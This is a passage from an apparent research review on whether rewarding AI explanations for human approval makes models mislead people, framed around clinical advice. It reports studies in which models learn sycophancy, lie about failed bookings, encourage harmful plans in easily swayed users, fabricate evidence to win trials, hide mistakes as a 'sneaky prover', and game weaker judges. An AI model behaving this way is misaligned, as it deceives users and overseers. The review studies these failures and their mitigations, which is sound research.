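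Without the human evaluation, it is also unclear whether the repaired training made people better judges. Even if a model is right 72% of the time, its wrong answers may have become more convincing. Each wrong answer would then do more harm, though there would be fewer of them.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators in real life often can't check everything. This argument has some merit, since a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read and the evaluators had three minutes. But an evaluator could look up a quotation, which the reward model could not. The original paper also presented its training as ordinary practice and did not mention the missing passages.

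The study is therefore good evidence that a model can mislead people when its reward hardly depends on the truth, but it is little help in estimating how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll still consider the general incentive to mislead clearly real, and they note that it has already affected commercial systems trained on user feedback.

### An update that users liked

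The best-documented commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had become sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

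OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

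The same preference for agreeable answers affected the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and the standard evaluations looked good. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

This case involved real users and a real product, but it does not isolate the cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data, and OpenAI has not published separate tests of each change. Sycophancy also differs from the kind of persuasion that would lead a doctor to accept a wrong drug. A sycophantic system changes its answer to fit what the person already thinks, instead of changing the person's mind. Both can win approval without being right.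 If a doctor hinted that she preferred mirtazapine, sycophantic software would recommend it and supply reasons.

### When two users in a hundred are easy to please

Carroll also helped lead an earlier study of training on user feedback, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. The conversations covered therapy, travel booking, advice on risky decisions, and politics.

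In the booking task, the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, and it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In the therapy task, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, because they rated encouragement highly.

Not every user would reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users being easily swayed. The model learned to recognise those users from the conversation and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. An average can hide such targeting. If 100 doctors each accept 40% of wrong recommendations, and the software learns to raise that figure to 90% for two of them, the average rises only to 41%.

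Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about reservations, but the model began to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. Adding standard safety data barely reduced the harmful advice in the therapy task, yet it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

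When the trained model gave harmful advice, its written reasoning nearly always justified the advice as being for the user's own good, even though the researchers had not rewarded the reasoning during training. Reading that reasoning would not have reliably warned anyone that the advice was harmful, either.

Simulated users, not real people, rated these conversations. The researchers chose what those users would reward, and in some tasks they deliberately made this unrealistic. The experiments show what training does when such users exist, but they can't show how many exist or whether doctors are among them. They do make it harder to dismiss the problem by arguing that most users would recognize a bad answer.

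### Rewarding a change of belief

A rating depends on many things besides whether an answer persuaded someone. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, published in October 2026, Wei, Desai and colleagues rewarded persuasion directly. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. One language model played a prosecutor and another played a juror. The prosecutor argued for conviction in three rounds, and after each one the juror stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting,

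reward = juror's final belief − juror's initial belief

The reward did not depend on whether the defendant was guilty or the argument was honest, although the prosecutor's instructions asked for honesty. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count any specific new fact not on the list as a fabrication.

They trained versions of the Qwen3 model with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 1,121 cases and tested them on 100 others. The larger model moved a sceptical juror from 10% sure of guilt to about 47% on average before training, and to about 96% afterwards. The smaller model moved the juror to about 59% before training and 96% afterwards. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six.

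In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note that was not in the evidence, and about "a public-house surveillance video", although surveillance video did not yet exist.

Honest arguments could also have earned a high reward. The researchers analysed 8,800 trials and found that the tactics associated with the largest changes in belief included false information, distorted evidence and telling the juror what to believe, but also logical argument and setting an early reference point. Training reinforced tactics that worked and were easy to find.

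The juror's instructions made fabrication unusually effective. According to them, the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but whatever he did reveal was "always true". The juror could discount a weak argument but had no reason to doubt an invented fact, which may be why scepticism protected it so little. By the end of training, the smaller model used false information in 73% of trials with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials with the sceptical one.

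A human juror would probably have found the surveillance video ridiculous. Medical fabrications can be harder to spot, because a doctor may have no quick way to check an invented trial result or a reading that the software attributes to last year's records.

The models also fabricated more in tasks they had not trained on. In one, a nutritionist advised a patient with low energy, using up to five claims that the researchers had marked as true (such as that exercise helps) or false (such as that herbal tea helps). In another, a seller described a house. After training on the trials alone, the larger model fabricated more than twice as many claims in these tasks as before. The nutrition task is the closest this research comes to medical advice, though all 28 versions used the same five claims.

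### Errors, deception and penalties

When the prosecutor asserts a fact that isn't in the evidence, it may be lying, or it may have failed to notice that the fact is missing. To distinguish the two, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asked the models whether each claim was true. They asked once outside the trial, with the case and the evidence in view, and once during it, as a question from the judge that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully.

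The models mistook some fabrications for real evidence even outside the trial, and they made this mistake more often in the prosecutor's role. Training made them worse at recognising the same set of fabrications, although the claims they invented late in training were more blatant and easier to spot. So at least some of the false claims seem to have been errors, and training for persuasion made such errors more common. But a model that has learned to win trials may defend its claim when questioned in role, so a wrong answer in that role doesn't prove an honest mistake.

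The distinction hardly matters to a doctor who reads an invented test result, but it matters more to a developer, who might hope to fix errors by teaching the model to check its facts. Wei and colleagues tried this, and the models learned to identify fabrications almost perfectly. But they kept using about as many misaligned tactics as before, the researchers' term for distortion and coercion.

Instructions had no lasting effect either. Before training, a prompt that defined every permitted and forbidden tactic reduced the use of forbidden ones by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Once training rewarded belief change, the models soon returned to those tactics, even when their written reasoning referred to the rules.

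Penalties worked better. The researchers had another language model look for 11 kinds of forbidden tactic, and changed the reward to

reward = change in belief − 0.3 × number of kinds of forbidden tactic used

A forbidden tactic now increased a model's reward only if it moved the juror by more than 30 percentage points. Use of these tactics fell by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. But training made the models only 27% and 26% more persuasive, compared with about 75% and 130% without penalties, though the models trained without penalties had started with a simpler prompt. When the models first imitated honest arguments written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, their use of forbidden tactics fell by 72% and 61%, and their persuasiveness rose by 31% and 49%.

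Coercion fell more than distortion. This may be partly because the penalty counted each kind of tactic only once per trial, so six invented facts were penalized no more than one.

The lost persuasiveness plainly hurts a company that earns money from each conviction or prescription. The juror loses little by no longer believing in a surveillance video, and is worse off only if the penalties also discourage honest arguments that would have corrected a mistaken belief. The experiment can't distinguish lost deception from lost honest persuasion, because the researchers scored every move towards conviction as a success, whatever the right verdict was.

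### People as the audience

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had language models talk to nearly 77,000 people in the UK about political issues. They trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. During later conversations, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model selected the one predicted to be most persuasive.

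For openly available Llama models, using a reward model to choose replies increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A small Llama model's effect on opinion rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

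Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, each of which corresponded to about 0.3 points of additional opinion change. Making false claims does not seem to have helped. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of model and methods made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

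This suggests that the Old Bailey result was partly due to its trusting juror, and that a system with no tendency to lie can still mislead people if its reward leads it to add reasons faster than it can get them right. In the earlier experiments on explanations, length and detail also raised people's confidence in wrong answers.

One comparison in the study may also bear on ordinary commercial training. The researchers tested two versions of GPT-4o that they believed were the same size. When instructed to persuade, the March 2025 version moved opinion by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had changed the training between versions, but outsiders don't know how, so they can't attribute the difference to rewards for approval.

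Political opinions also have no correct answers to check against, so the experiment could not measure overreliance. The researchers used the persuasion reward model only to choose among replies, not to retrain the models. Full training might have had a larger effect.

### Changing only the explanation

These systems could all change everything they told people. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024), only the explanation changed and the AI's recommendation stayed the same, so its experiments are the most direct evidence on what optimised explanations can do.

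In Li and Yin's study, people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. An AI gave them a recommendation, with an explanation showing how much each feature or word had supposedly contributed to it. Li and Yin recorded the decisions of 272 people and trained a small neural network to predict them from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. They then adjusted the contributions shown until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The adjusted explanation still had to favour the AI's recommendation overall, but it no longer had to reflect how the AI worked.

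In one set of experiments, researchers tried to make people's decisions unfair. In the income task, they adjusted the explanations so that people would judge men to be high earners and women to be low earners. In the reoffending task, they wanted people to predict that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. The adjusted explanations made decisions significantly less fair than two standard kinds of explanation did, on at least one measure, in three of the four tasks. The evidence was weaker in the toxicity task.

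In the other set, they aimed for the answer most likely to be right, which they estimated by combining the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgments. Accuracy improved significantly in three tasks but not in the toxicity task, where people already scored above 80% with standard explanations. The same method can therefore produce informative explanations if the target is a correct decision, though these would be no more faithful than the harmful ones.

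People didn't notice either kind of manipulation. They rated the adjusted explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones.

The method also needed little data. Each person in the first stage made 15 decisions, so the predictions for each task came from between 630 and 1,200 decisions. The predictions were right only 65% to 79% of the time, but that was enough for the method to work. Clinical software in regular use could record as many acceptances and refusals without anyone planning an experiment.

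### How close the evidence comes to a clinic

| Study or case | Who was persuaded | What the reward or target was | What could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 45 people | Predicted approval, or passing two easy tests | Answers with arguments, and programs |
| GPT-4o update | ChatGPT users | Users' ratings, among other rewards | Whole answers |
| Williams and colleagues | Language models | Simulated users' ratings | Whole answers |
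| Wei and colleagues | A language model | Change in belief | Whole arguments |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | About 77,000 people | Predicted change in opinion | Choice among replies |
| Li and Yin | 272 people for the predictions, about 1,200 in the tests | A chosen decision | Explanations only |

None of these studies trained a clinical system or used doctors as the audience. Researchers could settle the question for medicine by training a system's explanations on whether doctors accept its recommendations, keeping the recommendations the same, and comparing how many wrong ones doctors accept before and after the training.

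The human experiments deserve the most weight. Li and Yin show that optimised explanations can steer people who don't notice, but the researchers chose the harmful decisions themselves, so their result shows what is possible rather than what a company would produce by accident. Wen and colleagues come closer to testing such an accident, because they rewarded approval and measured overreliance in real people. However, their reward model was missing passages, so the size of the effect on questions is unreliable. Their programming result is more reliable, although programs aren't explanations and a reward for passing two tests is only a stand-in for human approval.

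The simulated experiments are better evidence about training than about people. They show that models quickly find misleading tactics and use them in new tasks, but the simulated users and jurors determined which tactics were rewarded. The GPT-4o case is stronger evidence than its lack of controls would suggest, because the company was trying to improve its product and its usual checks failed.

Most of the models retrained in these experiments were small, with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters. More capable systems may have less need to mislead, since they can earn approval by being right more often. But they are also better at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes conversations in which AI competed against elite debaters, four of them world champions.

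## Can systems be trained to give explanations that improve decisions?

Li and Yin's method harmed or improved people's decisions depending on the target they set. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) chose correct human decisions as the target and used their method, HD-RL, to train a language model to write explanations that lead to them.

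The main task was to tell whether a short post came from a person or an AI. The human posts were 2,260 Reddit texts from before ChatGPT's release. To produce the AI posts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 summarised each human post, then wrote a new one of the same length from the summary. The explanation readers saw was a list of two to six hints, without a verdict. Each hint began with "Look for" and named a feature such as informal wording or evenly balanced sentences.

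### From human decisions to a reward

Shu and colleagues first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who read posts with hints written by three commercial models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance, and recognised only 41.2% of the AI-written posts.

The researchers then trained a simulator, a set of five small neural networks, to predict how likely people were to answer "AI" after reading a post with a given set of hints. They had only about four decisions for each combination of post and hints, so the data were noisy. On posts held back from its training, the simulator picked the better of two explanations 64.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

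Finally, they trained a version of the Qwen 3.6 model to write hints. It wrote eight sets for each post, the simulator scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. If q is the predicted probability that a reader answers correctly,

reward = log q

The full objective subtracts two small penalties:

average of [log q − 0.04 × drift from the original model − 0.001 × length]

Drift measures how far the model's output has moved from what it would have written before training. The model's only input was the post, so it could score well only by picking up signs of who wrote it.

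The logarithm affects what the model learns to do when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a post has an 80% chance of being AI-written, and let r be the share of readers who answer "AI" after reading the hints. The expected reward is

0.8 × log r + 0.2 × log(1 − r)

which is highest when r is 0.8. If the reward were q itself, it would be highest when every reader gave the likelier answer. The logarithm therefore discourages hints that overstate the case, but at some cost in accuracy. Readers would be right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if they all gave the likelier answer. Shu and colleagues leave a comparison of the two rewards to future work.

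### Better decisions than with preferred explanations

In the randomised test, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions about 678 new posts. Each group saw the posts either alone or with hints from one of six sources. The estimates below adjust for differences between people and between posts.

| Source of hints | Accuracy overall | Human-written posts | AI-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
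| Untrained model | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| Untrained model with good and bad examples | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
| Model trained on people's preferences (RLHF) | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Model trained to classify posts itself | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| HD-RL with simulated readers' decisions | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| HD-RL | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

For the RLHF version, the researchers collected 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations and rewarded the model for writing the kind people chose. People preferred its hints to those of the commercial models 62.2% of the time, but they made much better decisions with HD-RL. The choices used for training may explain why, since when one explanation of an AI-written post suggested an AI author and the other a human one, people preferred the correct suggestion only 50.8% of the time. They also tended to prefer much longer explanations.

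Replacing the volunteers with a language model did not work nearly as well. With the original hints, the language model was right 76.4% of the time and people were right 51.3% of the time, so the model's decisions were a poor guide to what would help people.

The researchers did not run all seven conditions on their website at the same time, which weakens the comparison between groups because visitors may have differed from one period to another. The RLHF group was also small, with 97 people compared with 325 for HD-RL. Still, the lead of almost 10 percentage points is large, and a second task, which had no RLHF group, gave a similar result. When 480 people judged whether short speeches in the US Congress came from Democrats or Republicans, they were right 61.7% of the time with HD-RL, 51.2% with hints from an untrained model given examples, and 50.7% with the speech alone.

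### Informed or steered?

The reward is the same whether a reader understands the evidence or just follows a hint toward an answer. One AI-written post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous too". A model could write a hint that describes this phrase as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI, or as informal emotional language, which suggests a person. Both descriptions are accurate, and the model could choose whichever supports its own guess.

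HD-RL seems to have gained a lot from such choices. Shu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the hints, and it judged that 81.4% of HD-RL's explanations for AI-written posts pointed to features people associate with AI, compared with under 40% for every other method. On AI-written posts, people were right 65.3% of the time when the hints suggested an AI and 37.3% when they suggested a human. Those rates would predict an accuracy of 60.1% for HD-RL's readers (0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3%), close to the 60.8% they scored. The calculation is rough because the two rates don't come from HD-RL's readers alone, but it suggests that the readers' own judgment explains little of the result.

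The same figures partly test whether people could tell good hints from bad ones. If the hints count as a concealed recommendation, people followed it 65.3% of the time when it was right and 62.7% of the time when it was wrong. That is close to the pattern of a persuasive explanation, and accuracy rose because HD-RL's concealed recommendations were right more often. The comparison is imperfect because the posts that drew human-sounding hints may also have looked more human to readers.

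A stronger test would measure how often HD-RL's readers were right when the model misjudged the post. Shu and colleagues have released their data on human decisions but don't report these cases separately. About 19% of HD-RL's explanations for AI-written posts supported the wrong answer, which would correspond to roughly 340 decisions. The experiment also had no group that saw only a verdict. The model trained to classify posts was right 85.6% of the time on its own. Readers who saw only its verdict, followed it in a random 70% of cases and chose the opposite answer in the rest would have been right 64% of the time, the same as readers who saw HD-RL's explanations.

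Shu and colleagues deliberately left out the verdict because people tend to anchor on an answer once they have seen it. They can fairly claim that readers made better decisions, which most explanations don't achieve. But if the hints had taught people what AI writing looks like, accuracy should have risen with practice, especially since people learned the true author after every post. It did not detectably rise, though people judged only about 12 posts on average and the estimate pools all the groups.

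The simulator was also less reliable on explanations that the model had learned to write for it. It predicted that HD-RL's readers would be right 71.2% of the time, but they were right 63.7% of the time. For the version trained on simulated readers' decisions, its prediction was accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point. Longer training could widen the gap, as the model finds more hints that raise the simulator's predictions without helping people.

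### Ratings that wait for the outcome

Another way to stop rewarding advice that merely sounds good is to ask for the rating after the user has seen how their decision turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from customers simulated by a language model. In the usual version, the customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, but in the new one they did so only after choosing a product and finding out whether it met a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television.

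A chatbot can raise a customer's immediate rating by making a false claim about a product, because that rating depends on what the customer expects. A later rating depends on the product itself, which the claim can't change. Liang and colleagues show that this holds even when a model simulates the outcome, provided the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The simulation may be wrong, but training doesn't reward the chatbot for trying to distort it.

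The trained chatbots were then tested on 200 people. Satisfaction right after the conversation was almost the same for both, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained on later ratings. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement, satisfaction was 2.65 with the first chatbot and 3.71 with the second. The rate of regret, measured by whether buyers returned the product, was 64% with the first and 23% with the second. On a scale where buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1, people averaged −0.16 with the first chatbot, which is worse than buying nothing, and 0.43 with the second.

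This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but the software earns the same reward for a good purchase whether or not the customer understood its advice. Customers who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products, just as doctors don't see the effects of drugs they don't prescribe. A television's resolution can be looked up in a table, whereas mirtazapine's effect on a particular patient after six weeks is uncertain. If a simulation overrated mirtazapine, software trained on it would learn to overrate the drug too.

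### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues trained on deliberately wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large language model, the prover, wrote solutions to school maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right. The researchers told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky, and rewarded it as follows when the verifier scored a solution above average:

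| Prover's role | Right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | + verifier's score | − verifier's score |
| Sneaky | − verifier's score | + verifier's score |

Any solution with a below-average score earned −1. In each new round, the researchers trained a verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so it learned to catch tricks that had worked before. Ideally, the verifier would accept every solution from the helpful prover (an acceptance rate a1 of 1) and reject every wrong one (an acceptance rate a0 of 0).

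The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only right answers, the solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. When training used the verifier, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, people judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, although the prover now solved substantially more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for right answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to make it easy to check. Accuracy did not fall, but the researchers have not yet measured the effect on human readers.

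This method comes closest to rewarding informative explanations, because the verifier has to reject wrong answers as well as accept right ones. It also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes, called the sneaky prover. In a pilot with some design flaws, people found the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot in later rounds of training.

The training also needs known answers, and it suits maths because a solution, unlike a paragraph in favour of mirtazapine, contains everything needed to check it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that a person may misjudge even a check she has been told to make, so theoretical guarantees that assume a reliable verifier may not hold for people.

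### Arguments on both sides

In the earlier treatment example, the software won extra approvals by never mentioning a second genetic marker. An opposing system rewarded for each refusal would have an incentive to mention it. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about stories they could not read. Two copies of a language model had the text and argued for opposite answers, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. Participants were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single model that argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, and 60% with no help.

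The researchers also made the arguments more persuasive by generating many and keeping those that a model predicted the judge would like best. When the judges were language models, this made them more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. So optimising for approval can help a judge if someone contests the argument. But in these debates, a debater could refute a false claim with a genuine quotation, and medical arguments often can't be settled that way.

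In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. When the single adviser disagreed with them, people switched to its answer in 75% of cases where the adviser was right and 51% of cases where it was wrong.

Among participants whose views matched the scientific consensus, debate protected right answers without making people less likely to correct wrong ones, as an informative explanation should. Those who were right at first gave up their answer in only 13% of debates, compared with 36% of sessions with a single adviser. Those who were wrong at first corrected themselves about equally often with debate (43%) and with a single adviser (42%). Among participants sceptical of the consensus, the difference between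 debate and a single adviser could be due to chance.

Later results are less consistent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific topics on which about half the participants held a mistaken belief. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. But the debate group had only about 90 people, so 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered a small Gemma model's from 72.3% to 47.5%.

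Debate relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood, which may not hold when the people judging are unsure of the answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were as persuasive to such people when arguing for falsehoods as for truths. Those people heard only one side, so a critic arguing the other side might still have helped them. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped a weak AI judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

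Most of these experiments used debate only to help a judge decide. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it for training. A Google DeepMind model solved maths problems, another copy criticised its solutions, and a weaker model judged them. If a share r of the judge's votes went to the solver,

solver's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

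Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's peak accuracy rose slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. But the critic also had an incentive to persuade. In early runs, it won nearly every time by writing at length, which the judge wrongly took as a sign of quality, so the researchers had to limit it to at most 150 words.

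### What the recommendation left out

An explanation could also tell a doctor what the recommendation has failed to take into account. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a language model to find such facts, which they call complementary signals, in a text such as a radiologist's report. They defined the value of the signals as

best possible score with the recommendation and the signals − best possible score with the recommendation alone

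The model received more reward the closer its signals came to the most valuable ones in the text. It received no reward for a signal that was not in the text, and full reward for giving no signal when nothing in the text would help.

In a preregistered experiment, 232 people judged whether a chatbot's replies were toxic. They could see how one group of annotators had labelled each reply, and the correct answer was the majority view of all annotators. People were right 60.9% of the time with ComplLLM's signals and 49.8% without them. When they saw another model's direct prediction instead, they were right 48.2% of the time, even though that prediction was in theory more informative. This complicates the suspicion about HD-RL, since it shows that a prediction without an explanation doesn't always sway people.

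The gain also looks smaller beside the label everyone could already see, which matched the majority view 84.7% of the time in the test data. If the replies in the experiment were typical, people would have done much better by always accepting the label. Guo and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong labels, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the signals helped people catch errors.

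Guo and colleagues also tried ComplLLM on chest X-rays. A vision model predicted heart problems from the images, and ComplLLM looked for additional signals in radiologists' reports, such as fluid around the lungs. These signals raised the best attainable accuracy only from 81.9% to 83.9%, so there is a limit to how much they could help a doctor who already uses the prediction well. The researchers did not measure doctors' decisions, but they discussed six cases with two physicians, who found most of the signals sensible. In one case, the model had missed the patient's history of heart problems.

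Such omissions may be hard to avoid because the method discards rare signals whose value it can't estimate reliably. Notes about earlier trouble with mirtazapine, for example, might appear in too few records for the method to keep them.

### Training when outcomes come late

Medicine can supply what these methods need for some decisions but not others.

| Method | What training needs | Where medicine could provide it |
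|---|---|---|
| HD-RL | Known answers and thousands of human decisions | Diagnoses that a biopsy or scan soon confirms |
| RLHS | Real or simulated outcomes | Treatments with quick, measurable effects, such as blood-pressure drugs |
| Prover-verifier training | Known answers and reasons that a reader can check | Dose calculations and drug interactions |
| Debate | A capable opponent and a competent judge | Treatment choices, even without a known answer |
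| ComplLLM | Many past cases with recommendations and outcomes | Diagnoses that blood tests confirm at the same visit |

ComplLLM is the closest to being used in diagnosis. It has already run on hospital data, where blood tests from the same visit served as the correct answers, and its training doesn't require doctors to make thousands of decisions first, as HD-RL's does. The 46 physicians in the CORA study made 736 decisions, about one-thirtieth of the number that Shu and colleagues collected, and the poor result with simulated readers suggests that language models can't simply make the remaining decisions in place of doctors.

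When a treatment's outcomes take years to appear, developers could train on old records instead of waiting. But doctors tend to give different drugs to different kinds of patient, so a drug reserved for the most severely ill will look worse than it is. Randomised trials avoid this bias, but they cover fewer drugs and often exclude patients with several illnesses. RLHS could use trial data to simulate outcomes, but the simulation would be least reliable for the patients the trials left out.

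Debate is the most promising option for choosing an antidepressant, because systems can be trained to debate without anyone knowing which drug is best. An opponent with access to the whole record could bring up the man's earlier trouble with mirtazapine. It couldn't mention something he had told only his doctor, and a doctor with ten minutes per patient may not have time to read both sides. Researchers would still need some cases with known answers to find out whether the debates helped.

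Developers could adapt HD-RL to reward the model more directly for helping doctors catch errors. They could set the recommendations in advance, make some wrong without marking which, and train the model to explain them. The model would earn a reward when doctors accepted the right recommendations and rejected the wrong ones. Since it couldn't change the recommendations, it would do best by including facts that doctors could use to judge them. Penalties for misleading tactics, like those in the Old Bailey experiments, could discourage it from inventing facts.

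## Which ways of presenting advice, and which rules, leave a doctor able to disagree?

Hospitals can rarely retrain the clinical software they buy, but they can often decide when its advice appears and what appears beside it. A good arrangement leads doctors to reject more wrong recommendations without also rejecting many right ones. Researchers have tested several arrangements, mostly with laypeople, but some studies did not measure both effects.

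### Deciding first

A cognitive forcing step makes people think about a case before they can accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

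When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people agreed with it 64% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing step. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with a forcing step, still well below the 49% who found it without AI. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another.

Accuracy across all the meals was about the same, at 56% with immediate advice and 57% with forcing steps. These averages imply that, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing step. So forcing steps, which helped people when the AI was wrong, probably made them less accurate when it was right, although a gap of 5 points could be due to chance.

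The researchers report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. This finding is based on correlations. People who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Forcing steps did not significantly lower average trust or preference, but people found designs with them more complex. The steps also helped some people more than others. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thought got the whole substitution right 11% of the time with a forcing step and 2% without. For everyone else the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

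People who decide first can still be swayed by wrong advice. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants judged possible skin cancers alone and then again with AI advice. Accuracy rose on every case where the AI was right and fell on every case where it was wrong, even though more than half of the participants were initially right about two of the three cases the AI got wrong. Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they applied their framework for measuring reliance to an earlier experiment. Deciding first can bring people's reliance closer to the ideal, but it doesn't necessarily help them recognize when the AI's judgment is better than their own.

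### Evidence without a verdict

A forcing step delays the recommendation, but the explanation that follows still gives reasons for the AI's answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes software that need not recommend anything. The doctor names a possible diagnosis, and the software lists the evidence for and against it. In his example, a program for skin lesions narrows seven diagnoses to three, and the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma. The lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then ask about melanoma.

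Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists to support this approach. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Trainees who settled on an early idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Ordinary explanations seldom supply such evidence. Miller accepts that recommendations may still work best for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale.

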